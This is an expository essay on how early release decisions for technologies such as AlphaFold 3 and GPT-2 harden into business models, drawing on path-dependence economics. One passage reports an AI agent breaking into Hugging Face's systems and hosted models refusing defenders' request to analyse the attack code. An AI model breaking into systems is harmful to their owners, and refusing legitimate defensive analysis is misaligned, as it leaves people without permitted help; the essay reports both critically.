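# How early decisions about releasing a technology harden into business models: AI, biology and cryptography

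## Release norms and the uncertainty in which they are set

The makers of a new technology usually have to decide early who may use it and how much to publish about it, before they know what it is worth or what harm it could do. Customers, competitors and governments then base their own plans on those decisions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), biology and cryptography have all faced this problem, because much of what they make is easy to copy and some of it is easy to misuse.

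Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, faced such a decision in May 2024. It had built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's research. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The program's value to a drug company was hard to judge. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe cautioned that a better structure "does not take you directly to a drug". The dangers were hard to judge too, and DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts on what its AlphaFold models could do and what risks they might pose, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*.

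The companies published a paper in *Nature* with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run, but withheld the working code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 for free through a website, but only for non-commercial research on a fixed list of molecules, and at first only ten times a day. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that one of the journal's reviewers asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Six months after publication, DeepMind gave academics the code and the trained model. In February 2026, according to the news story *An AlphaFold 4*, Isomorphic announced a stronger system but kept it entirely in-house, publishing only a 27-page technical report.

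A release norm is a shared expectation about who gets access to a new technology or result, in what form, and what its makers publish about it. These norms are mostly unwritten, and often the clearest evidence that one exists is people's anger when somebody breaks it. One company's decision can help create a norm. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, other researchers built their own tools on it, and by 2024 they expected DeepMind to do the same again. The letter's signatories complained of "several deviations from our community's standards". Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, worried that standards across the field might drop if *Nature* excused a company from a rule that it applied to academics.

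### What "open" and "closed" run together

AlphaFold 3 was partly open in May 2024. DeepMind had decided separately whether to publish a paper, the code, the training data and the trained model, whether to let people use the model without getting a copy, and who could use it.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a trained model as a file of code that defines the model's structure, plus a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are found through training and set the strength of the connections inside the network. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Someone who has only the training code must repeat the training, which for a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or far more. Someone who has only pseudocode must first write the program, which the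 AlphaFold 3 protesters estimated would take months.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers. A user sends a question or a protein sequence and gets an answer back, and the developer can charge for use, monitor it and cut the user off. Other programs connect to the model directly through an application programming interface (API).

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts these possibilities on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

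| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | Look for harm and delay the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Monitor, charge, refuse, withdraw | Midjourney |
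| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with customisation | The same, with limits on the rate of use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Enforce a licence, if it can find the breach | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman herself says the scale is a simplification. Staged release is more a sequence of steps over time than a position on the scale. Limits on who gets access can also apply at the other levels, since a developer can offer a website, an API or a download to everyone or only to people it has approved. Approval works much better for a website than for a download, because the developer can't control what happens to downloaded copies. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Licences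 are weak for the same reason. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence terms forbade.

A developer can move from hosting a model to publishing its weights, but cannot take the weights back afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use. Even so, a download may be of little use to most people. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it.

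The word "open" obscures differences in how firms release AI systems. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) observes that many firms claim openness on only some of these dimensions, and with conditions. Other models remain unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that some staff at the two companies doubt that some of these models should ever be released.

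### Rights and duties over knowledge

A scale of access leaves out who is entitled to what. To describe this, Shevlane borrows the concept of a knowledge-control regime from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project while it was under way. Hilgartner defines it as an arrangement of people, places, objects and relationships that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and therapist-patient confidentiality. Some regimes restrict knowledge and others exist to spread it, and either law or informal custom can sustain them.

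Each entitlement has a counterpart for someone else. If a reader has a right to the data behind an experiment, the authors have a duty to supply it. If a scientist is free to pass on a result, nobody else has a right to stop her. Someone may also have the power to change these entitlements. *Nature*'s written policy gave readers a right to the code behind a paper, but the editors kept the power to waive the authors' duty to supply it, and they did so for AlphaFold 3. The protesters objected to that waiver at least as much as to DeepMind's secrecy.

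Shevlane found that the main release regime in AI was the academic conference. Once researchers publish there, nobody owns the ideas, and the authors can demand a citation but cannot control what others do with the work. The norm is also to upload code, data and weights so that colleagues can check the results. Risk to the public had no specific role in this regime. Shevlane says models had "diplomatic immunity", meaning that scientists treated them as pieces of knowledge although they were also working machines.

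His study, based on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, follows three attempts to take risk into account. Two were OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The third was at NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference in the field, which in 2020 began to review papers on ethical grounds and to require a statement of each paper's broader impact. The conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year. Reviewers flagged 13, and the conference rejected four of them. Researchers protested that the vast majority of papers had no ethical significance of their own, and the 2021 organisers weakened the requirement.

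Shevlane also asks where each regime gets its power. A conference has some because researchers need it to accept their papers. A company that holds the only copy of a model has a great deal until somebody else builds a similar one. Governments were nearly absent from AI publication decisions in those years, unlike in nuclear physics, influenza research and computer security. Shevlane thought this might change, and in at least one important case it has. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic saying that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their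 methods. The regime in this case covers a mathematical finding as well as the models that helped to produce it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology-policy researcher at the University of Aston, gave the standard argument against waiting until a technology's effects are clear before making choices about it. The argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that early on, when a technology is easy to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

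In one of his mechanisms, an early guess can produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. To be safe, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks correct and the planners build again, without ever making a fair comparison with a smaller, more varied system. A release rule could reinforce itself in a similar way, since a laboratory that never lets outsiders work with its model will gather little evidence that it could safely do so.

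*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues against fatalistic readings of Collingridge, who did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices whose errors can be found quickly and repaired at low cost, and to favour low fixed costs when the cost of repair is unknown. His critics reply that he separated technology too sharply from society and gave little guidance on who should take part in the decisions.

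By his test, hosted access looks like the prudent choice for a new AI model because the developer can withdraw it. That seems right as far as the technology goes, but less obviously so once the developer's payroll and customers depend on hosting.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In Collingridge's dilemma, the harms of a new technology are not the only effects that are hard to foresee. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) lists economic effects, along with technological and social ones, among the things nobody can foresee at the start. When making release decisions, it helps to separate uncertainty about harm from uncertainty about economic effects.

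Uncertainty about harm covers who could do damage with the technology, how much, whether they could do it anyway by other means, and what damage withholding it could do. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with a downloadable model on its own machines. Commey (2026) recounts the incident in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and concludes more generally that restriction can delay defenders more than skilled attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster.

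Commercial uncertainty means that the developer does not yet know whether, how or for whom the technology will earn money. It is settled by different evidence than uncertainty about misuse, and probably sooner, because developers get sales figures every month, while an attack that never happened leaves no record.

Safety and commercial reasons for restricting a model are hard to separate because much of this technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that designs proteins might help someone make a toxin or help a laboratory make the antitoxin. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) adds that the largest barrier to misuse is still the step from a digital design to a working physical protein, so even experts who agree on what a program can do may disagree about the danger. Skill in biology,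 chemistry and programming is also what customers pay for, so a developer that restricts a capable model is often protecting a commercial asset as well as limiting a hazard.

Commey's model makes it possible to state the consequence exactly. He writes the aim of a private laboratory as

$$U_L(r) = \pi_r - \chi J_r$$

where $r$ is the release policy, $\pi_r$ the profit under that policy, $J_r$ the total harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and $\chi$ the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. It follows that the laboratory prefers controlled access, $C$, to open release, $O$, whenever

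$$\pi_C - \pi_O > \chi\,(J_C - J_O).$$

Suppose control brings in more money and causes less harm. The left side is then positive and the right side is zero or negative, so the inequality holds for every non-negative value of $\chi$. A laboratory that cares only about money therefore makes the same choice as one that counts every injury as its own. An outsider who sees only the choice learns nothing about $\chi$, and the laboratory can later give either money or harm reduction as its reason without contradicting anything it did.

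A company can also justify openness on both commercial and scientific grounds. Commey notes that publishing a model can win users, undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A company that benefits in these ways can say, perhaps sincerely, that it publishes for the sake of science.

The commercial and biosecurity reasons for restricting AlphaFold 3 came from different people. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind cited "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, named biosecurity among the factors the journal weighs when it excuses authors from sharing code. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who wrote Undark's *Why AlphaFold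 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, found no statement in which DeepMind itself gave biosecurity as the reason. He also pointed to AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model for studying genetic disease, for which the company did cite unsafe uses and published the code but withheld parts of the model.

That comparison is a good way to infer a developer's motives, because it looks at what the same developer did when safety was the declared purpose. The details of a restriction also help. AlphaFold 3's daily limit and fixed list of molecules could serve safety or commercial interests. The ban on commercial use is harder to read as a safety measure, since it keeps out drug companies but would do little to stop someone who wanted to make a poison.

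A rule set under both uncertainties can fail in two ways. The first is entrenchment, in which the rule remains after the reason for it has gone. (Collingridge used the word for technologies that have become hard to change, and rules can harden in much the same way.) This can happen without bad faith. A laboratory may keep refusing access because nobody has the job of checking whether the danger has passed, and researchers may keep uploading weights for colleagues to check long after most of those colleagues have lost the means to run them. The second is repurposing, in which someone who gains from a rule made for one purpose, such as safety, uses it for another, such as keeping out competitors. Repurposing is hard to detect because it can begin while the original danger is still real, when everything the developer says about safety may be true.

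## When an early choice becomes hard to reverse

A rule can outlive its reason, or come to serve another purpose, only if it lasts. Economists have studied this persistence mainly in technical standards, such as the width of railway track. More than half of the world's railway routes use rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Puffert traces this width to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, in northern England, where the railway pioneer George Stephenson had worked with it. Engineers since then have mostly favoured broader track, but a new line has to match its neighbours for trains to run between them. An existing line almost never replaces all its rails and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

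An early choice that becomes hard to reverse is an example of path dependence, in which early events, even small ones, make certain later outcomes more likely through self-reinforcement. Path dependence can end in lock-in, where switching to another option costs more than any single actor will pay, even if that option is better. Collingridge observed that technologies get harder to control over time. Path dependence is one explanation, and it also helps identify when an early choice should stay easy to change.

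### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard model of how an early choice becomes hard to reverse comes from W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, and was published in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the first version, describes two new technologies competing to replace an old one. Users choose one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Half prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and an observer cannot predict which kind of user will come next. Each technology also becomes more useful to the next user as more people adopt it, for instance because experience leads to better designs. Each user chooses whichever technology is better for them at the time and keeps it.

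Suppose the two options are ways of using AI models: hosted access and downloadable weights. A small firm without specialised processors may prefer hosted access, while a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines may prefer weights. Suppose each adopter values its favourite option at 4 more than the other, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value, because a popular option attracts software tools and trained staff. If $n_H$ adopters have already chosen hosted access and $n_W$ have chosen weights, the payoffs are:

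| Adopter | Payoff from hosted access | Payoff from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers hosted access | $4 + n_H$ | $n_W$ |
| Prefers weights | $n_H$ | $4 + n_W$ |

The hospital will choose hosted access once $n_H$ leads $n_W$ by 5. (At a lead of 4 the payoffs are equal, and the example assumes that adopters then follow their own preference.) The hospital's choice raises the lead to 6, so the next adopter has even more reason to choose hosted access, whatever it would naturally prefer. From then on, every adopter chooses hosted access. Likewise, once weights lead by 5, every later adopter chooses weights.

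Between the barriers, the lead $d = n_H - n_W$ rises or falls by one with each arrival, with equal probability. Let $P(d)$ be the chance that hosted access eventually wins from a lead of $d$. It must equal the average of the chances one step up and one step down:

$$P(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(d+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(d-1), \qquad P(-5) = 0, \quad P(5) = 1.$$

A quantity that always equals the average of its two neighbours lies on a straight line, so

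$$P(d) = \frac{5+d}{10}.$$

From an even start, hosted access has a 50% chance of reaching its barrier first. With a lead of 2 adopters the chance is 70%, and with a lead of 4 it is 90%. So if the first two adopters both happen to be small firms without processors, the chance rises to 70%, although nothing about the two options or the wider population has changed. From an even start, the market takes 25 adopters on average to reach one of the barriers.

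Small events matter less when most people want the same thing. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note, treats the model as a random walk and includes a formula for unequal preferences. If 60% of adopters prefer hosted access, it wins about 88% of the time from an even start and about 72% of the time after falling two adopters behind. A historian who saw it win could easily overestimate how much the first few customers mattered.

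Arthur drew four conclusions about markets in which popularity makes an option more attractive. The winner may be worse than the loser would have been. Observers cannot predict the winner even if they know everyone's preferences. Chance events at the start do not average out. Once the market has passed a certain point, a small tax or subsidy no longer changes what anyone chooses. A subsidy big enough to revive the losing option may drive out the winner instead, so a government that wants both to survive has very little room for error.

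### How far the model fits AI releases

Arthur assumed that nobody owned or priced the competing technologies, which fits AI poorly. A company that sells hosted access can cut its price to attract early customers, and a company that publishes weights can pay for software that makes them easier to use. Many customers can also change supplier or use both kinds of model, whereas the users in Arthur's model keep their first choice.

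Arthur's model also has one option taking the whole market, but he noted that two can coexist if the benefits of popularity level off. Two technologies can also coexist when users' circumstances differ. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different cotton, and one machine worked well with a narrow range while the other could handle more grades.

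Hosted and downloadable models look more like the spinning machines than like railway track. Moonshot was still publishing weights in July 2026, years after hosted access became a large business. Hugging Face's security team needed a downloadable model because the hosted ones refused its request. Lock-in seems more likely within a single company, whose staff, equipment and contracts all depend on one way of releasing models, than across the AI market.

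A process can also be path dependent without producing a single winner. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the example of an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at almost any value, and the early draws affect it most. An industry's mix of open and closed releases could be path dependent in this way, with neither practice disappearing.

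### What reinforces a choice inside an organisation

Pierson, a political scientist, took four sources of self-reinforcement from Arthur's later work: large set-up costs, learning, the benefits of coordinating with others, and expectations about what others will do. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) adapted the theory to organisations in *Organizational Path Dependence*. Their list is similar but replaces set-up costs with complementarity, where two activities are worth more together than apart.

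Sunk investment is the most familiar reason an early choice becomes hard to reverse, and the easiest to misuse. Economists usually advise people to ignore money they can't recover, and Sydow and colleagues argue that past spending alone does not create path dependence, since otherwise every investment would. Past spending matters when it continues to make one option cheaper. A laboratory that has built servers, a billing system and software to detect abuse can add another customer for its hosted model at little cost, but much of that investment loses its use if the laboratory publishes the model's weights instead. Pierson avoids the phrase "sunk costs" because the earlier investment still brings benefits that a new option would have to match.

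Learning also makes an early choice harder to reverse. Staff who run a vetting scheme get better at checking applicants, while nobody gains experience of releasing a model safely by other means. Sydow and colleagues cite research on newspapers whose well-practised routines for producing a printed paper left them unable to exploit opportunities online. Those routines were harder to give up because they had worked well.

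Customers and companies that sell complementary products add to the pressure on a developer to keep its early choice. A business that builds its software around a hosted model wants the service to continue, and other firms may then sell tools that work only with that service. People also build tools for published weights and specialize in using them. Either pattern can strengthen before the benefits arrive, because software companies invest in the form of access they expect others to use.

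The role of vested interests is more contentious. Pierson argues that people with authority can use it to change the rules in ways that increase their own power, which makes the next change easier. For example, a firm that already meets a costly safety requirement might help to write it into law. Sydow and colleagues treat power as part of the setting in which self-reinforcement happens, not as a separate mechanism. This disagreement affects what counts as evidence of path dependence. If a company wants to keep a rule and has the power to do so, path dependence isn't needed to explain its behaviour. Pierson's argument applies when the rule itself has increased that power.

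Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases. At first an organisation has a fairly wide choice, though its history and culture already limit its options. Then a decision, which can be large and deliberate, sets off a self-reinforcing process that narrows those options further. Finally, one pattern dominates. They picture this last phase as a corridor with some room to move, because managers can give orders and staff interpret rules differently. A laboratory might change its prices, approved users and monitoring several times without seriously considering another form of release.

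How hard a choice is to undo also depends on what reinforces it. If people follow a rule mainly because everyone else does, a credible announcement that everyone will switch may be enough to change it. Skills are harder to transfer, so the new option may need a subsidy while people learn to use it.

### The value of waiting and the chance of reopening

Withholding weights is technically reversible, unlike publishing them, but the forces just described can make it hard to reverse in practice. A developer choosing between the two has to consider how likely it is to change course later, as well as whether it could.

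The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem, and they count benefits and harms to everyone. A developer can publish a model's weights now or wait for one period. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 immediately. In the next period the model turns out to be harmless with a probability of 70%, which brings another 10, or harmful with a probability of 30%, which causes a loss of 40. The expected value is

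$$10 + 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 40 = 5.$$

If the developer waits, it gives up the first 10. Suppose it learns in the meantime whether the model is harmful, and publishes only if it is harmless. The expected value is then

$$0.7 \times 10 = 7.$$

Waiting is better than publishing now by 2, even though publishing now would be better than never publishing. That difference of 2 is the option value, which is the value of keeping the decision open until more is known.

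The calculation assumes that the developer will really reconsider. Let $q$ be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the weights stay private and bring no benefit. Waiting is now worth $7q$, so it beats publishing immediately only if

$$7q > 5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

If a real review has only a 50% chance of happening, waiting is worth 3.5 and publishing now is better. "We can always release it later" is therefore a weak argument from a company that has never reopened such a decision.

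Hosted access changes the result because people benefit from the model while the developer waits. If hosting brings a benefit of $h$ and no harm in the first period, waiting is worth $h + 7q$ and the required probability falls to $(5-h)/7$. With $h = 3$, it is 2/7, or about 29%. If hosting also brings 3 in the second period whenever the weights stay private, waiting is worth 6 even if the developer never reconsiders, which is more than publishing now is worth.

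That makes hosting a good first choice in this example, but the chance of reopening the decision still matters a great deal. If a review were certain, hosting a harmless model and then publishing it would be worth 10.9 instead of 6. A developer could be right to start with hosted access and still lose nearly half of the possible benefit by never reviewing the decision.

The developer may also have little reason to check whether the model is harmless. Suppose it earns 2 from hosting in the second period and would earn nothing from published weights. If the model proves harmless, publishing the weights would raise the total benefit from 3 to 10, but the developer would lose 2. Success with hosting can therefore lower $q$ while making the original decision look better.

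The example overstates the value of waiting by assuming that one period is enough to find out whether the weights are dangerous. Hosted use can show what people ask a model to do, but it reveals much less about what they would do after retraining it on their own machines. Waiting is also worth less if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime, because the harm may then happen anyway.

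The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, makes a general case for keeping options open longer than impatient market participants would like. He thinks governments should usually improve the information available before an irreversible commitment rather than try to pick the winning technology themselves. He accepts that delay hurts people who could have used the technology now, and says the right length of delay depends on how fast useful information is likely to arrive. Waiting doesn't improve the decision if nobody collects evidence in the meantime.

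### How common is avoidable lock-in?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior option that people could feasibly have avoided. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with different versions of the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for VHS |
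|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but no loss results | The formats were equally good |
| Second | The choice looks wrong later, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax later proved better in ways that buyers could not foresee |
| Third | People knew of a better and feasible option, but did not take it | Buyers had enough information to see that Betamax was better, but could not coordinate |

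Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two as common and unremarkable. They say the third should be rare, because people who would gain from a better option have a reason to pay for the change.

They make the argument with a second example of Arthur's, in which all adopters have the same preferences. Technology A gives the first adopters a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Every adopter chooses A, although B would give a higher payoff than A if each had the same number of users and that number was above 30. If payoffs rise only after each group of ten adoptions, 100 adopters would receive a total of 1,450 from A, but 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

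Liebowitz and Margolis ask who knows these numbers. If nobody does, choosing A may be unfortunate, but it isn't an avoidable mistake. If somebody does, that person could buy the rights to B, pay early adopters to use it, and recover the money from later adopters. Avoidable lock-in therefore requires that someone knows enough to see the better option but nobody manages to profit from that knowledge.

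They also dispute the history. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in 1977 with a longer recording time, and by the middle of 1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one. If buyers cared most about recording time, they abandoned an early leader for a better product. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) cites a laboratory experiment with a similar result. In sixty rounds of competition between platforms, participants never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start.

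Klein's title refers to the QWERTY keyboard, the most famous supposed case of lock-in. David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because they trained on the machines that offices already owned. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout unreliable and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. But he adds that they never addressed David's explanation of how early typing lessons led to QWERTY's initial success. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that the layout resulted from deliberate design and an intellectual property strategy. These disputes make QWERTY a poor case on which to rest the theory of lock-in.

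Arthur replied to Liebowitz and Margolis's critique partly by explaining his assumptions. In his example, each adopter's payoff depends only on how many people adopted before them. Early users of B would never share in the later gains, so knowing the future would not by itself persuade them to go first. His 1983 paper also excluded patented and proprietary methods, which an owner could use to coordinate adopters. These points defend the logic of his theoretical model but narrow the range of cases it covers, leaving out most commercial AI models.

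David objects that Liebowitz and Margolis define serious lock-in so strictly that it could hardly exist, because rational people would already have made any change that could leave everybody better off after paying all its costs. For David, lock-in means that a system has settled into a stable state, good or bad, and will stay there unless something outside disturbs it. He also points out that a high cost of switching today may itself result from an earlier decision. Before 2000, for example, programmers had to repair old software that would have malfunctioned when the date changed. The repairs were worth making, but a different date format might have avoided the expense.

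Pierson adds that the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis rely on are weaker outside markets. An investor can buy a patent but cannot buy the future benefits of a better political institution. Politicians often have short time horizons, and many political procedures favour the existing rule.

For release decisions, Liebowitz and Margolis are right to demand evidence that somebody knew of a better option. Such evidence is hard to find because commercial uncertainty leaves a developer little chance of foreseeing what its customers will later depend on. Many bad outcomes will therefore be second-degree mistakes, visible only afterwards. David's point still applies to them. A developer that doesn't know the right rule can often foresee that the one it chooses might be wrong, and can make that rule easier to change.

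The market remedy is also weaker for AI than it was in the contest over video recorders. Outside researchers might gain a lot from access to a model, and the public might gain from tighter restrictions, but neither group can easily pay a laboratory to change its policy.

People also sometimes make a rule hard to change on purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that people may make a political bargain hard to alter so that the parties have to keep to it. A safety commitment that a company could drop whenever it became expensive would be worth little. A rule can therefore be hard to reverse without anything having gone wrong.

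### Four tests for a case

Researchers can easily describe almost any history as path dependence, because every present arrangement has a past. Sydow and colleagues ask them to begin with the persistent behaviour and then identify the mechanism that reinforced it. Four questions help to separate path dependence from other explanations for the history of a release decision, and AlphaFold 3 illustrates how they work.

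1. **Was another choice open?** The decision-makers must have had a realistic alternative at the time. DeepMind did, since it had published the code of AlphaFold 2 three years earlier.

2. **Did a reinforcing process follow?** There should be evidence that the choice itself brought in customers, skills, investments or allies that made the same choice more attractive later. It isn't enough that the rule lasted. Isomorphic's secrecy about its 2026 system, for example, does not by itself establish that the restrictions of 2024 led to it.

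3. **Would costs or intentions have led there anyway?** If one option was always much cheaper, or the developer planned the outcome from the start, the early decision may have changed little. This is the weakest point in a path-dependent account of AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic already existed to discover drugs, and DeepMind openly wanted to protect that business.

4. **Was the choice later reversed?** A reversal shows that the cost of switching was not prohibitive, at least for the actor who made the change. DeepMind reversed its choice for academics within months, but not for commercial users. The answer can differ for different parts of the same decision.

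The third question is usually the hardest to answer because nobody can rerun history with a different first choice. It helps to compare similar companies that started with different rules, or two products of one company, such as AlphaFold 3 and AlphaMissense. Records from the time are better evidence than later recollections, because people who have built a business on a decision have good reason to remember it as inevitable.

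Even a case that passes all four tests is weak evidence of how often early choices harden. Suppose 16 of 20 release decisions that became hard to reverse had brought in revenue early, and so had 64 of 80 decisions that never hardened. The share is 80% in both groups, so early revenue does not distinguish them. Someone who studied only the 20 hardened cases could not see this and might conclude that early revenue was the cause.

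Studying only early decisions that became hard to reverse can show how this happens, but not how often it happens or what usually causes it. Answering those questions requires paying equal attention to decisions that people reversed, which are harder to find because historians seldom write about rules that lasted only a few months.

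## Revenue and customers: from GPT-2's staged release to paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI made two decisions about releasing language models, and only the later one lasted. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but released only the smallest version. By November it had released every version. In June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, a service that let customers use the much larger GPT-3 over the internet, and did not release the weights. Selling hosted access then became its business. The two decisions are easier to compare than most episodes in the history of technology because the same laboratory made both and worried about the same kinds of misuse.

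### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI, a research laboratory founded as a non-profit in 2015, trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI published the smallest first and looked for harm before releasing each larger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's own account of these releases. Shevlane describes what other groups were doing in the meantime.

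| 2019 | What OpenAI published | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million, with sample outputs from all four sizes | A team in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model for writing fake news, and held back its largest version |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University published a model nearly as good as the largest GPT-2 |
| September | | Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Seattle team published the largest Grover |
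| November | 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Shevlane, who gives OpenAI's staff pseudonyms, reports that a senior employee he calls Cameron had generated fake stories about Brexit and was shaken by how good they were. Shevlane found that OpenAI also wanted to start a norm for how laboratories release models. Cameron described withholding GPT-2 as partly symbolic, because if laboratories did not change their habits while the models were fairly harmless, they would not be ready a few years later when it mattered.

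Four institutions got early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's fake news, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners paid nothing but could use the model only for approved research. They had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. It could also give partners a secure interface for generating text from the model, either instead of a copy or alongside one. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, which Solaiman and colleagues listed as something to fix.

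The partners' results were mixed. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. At Cornell, readers judged hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up using articles that were not hand-picked found a smaller gap in credibility between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. OpenAI had therefore already released most of the model's persuasive ability by August, when it published the 774-million version.

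Detection was not a full answer either. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector erred 5% of the time on both machine and human posts, it would correctly flag 95 machine posts but wrongly flag 495 human ones.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. Its staff saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and this had declined by mid-May. They found no direct misuse in public forums. That is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it is much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals. They knew that several governments had experimented with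 GPT-2 and similar models.

### The replications

Staged release depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its training text came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

Even that sum was not a great obstacle, because Google was giving researchers free computing. It rented out its own AI chips and wanted researchers to show what the chips could do. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, used about $43,000 worth of free computing and roughly 200 hours of his vacation to train what he believed was a copy of the largest GPT-2. The students at Brown used $500,000 worth, most of it wasted on experiments, and one of them thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Google's competitor Nvidia published code for training such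 models on its own chips.

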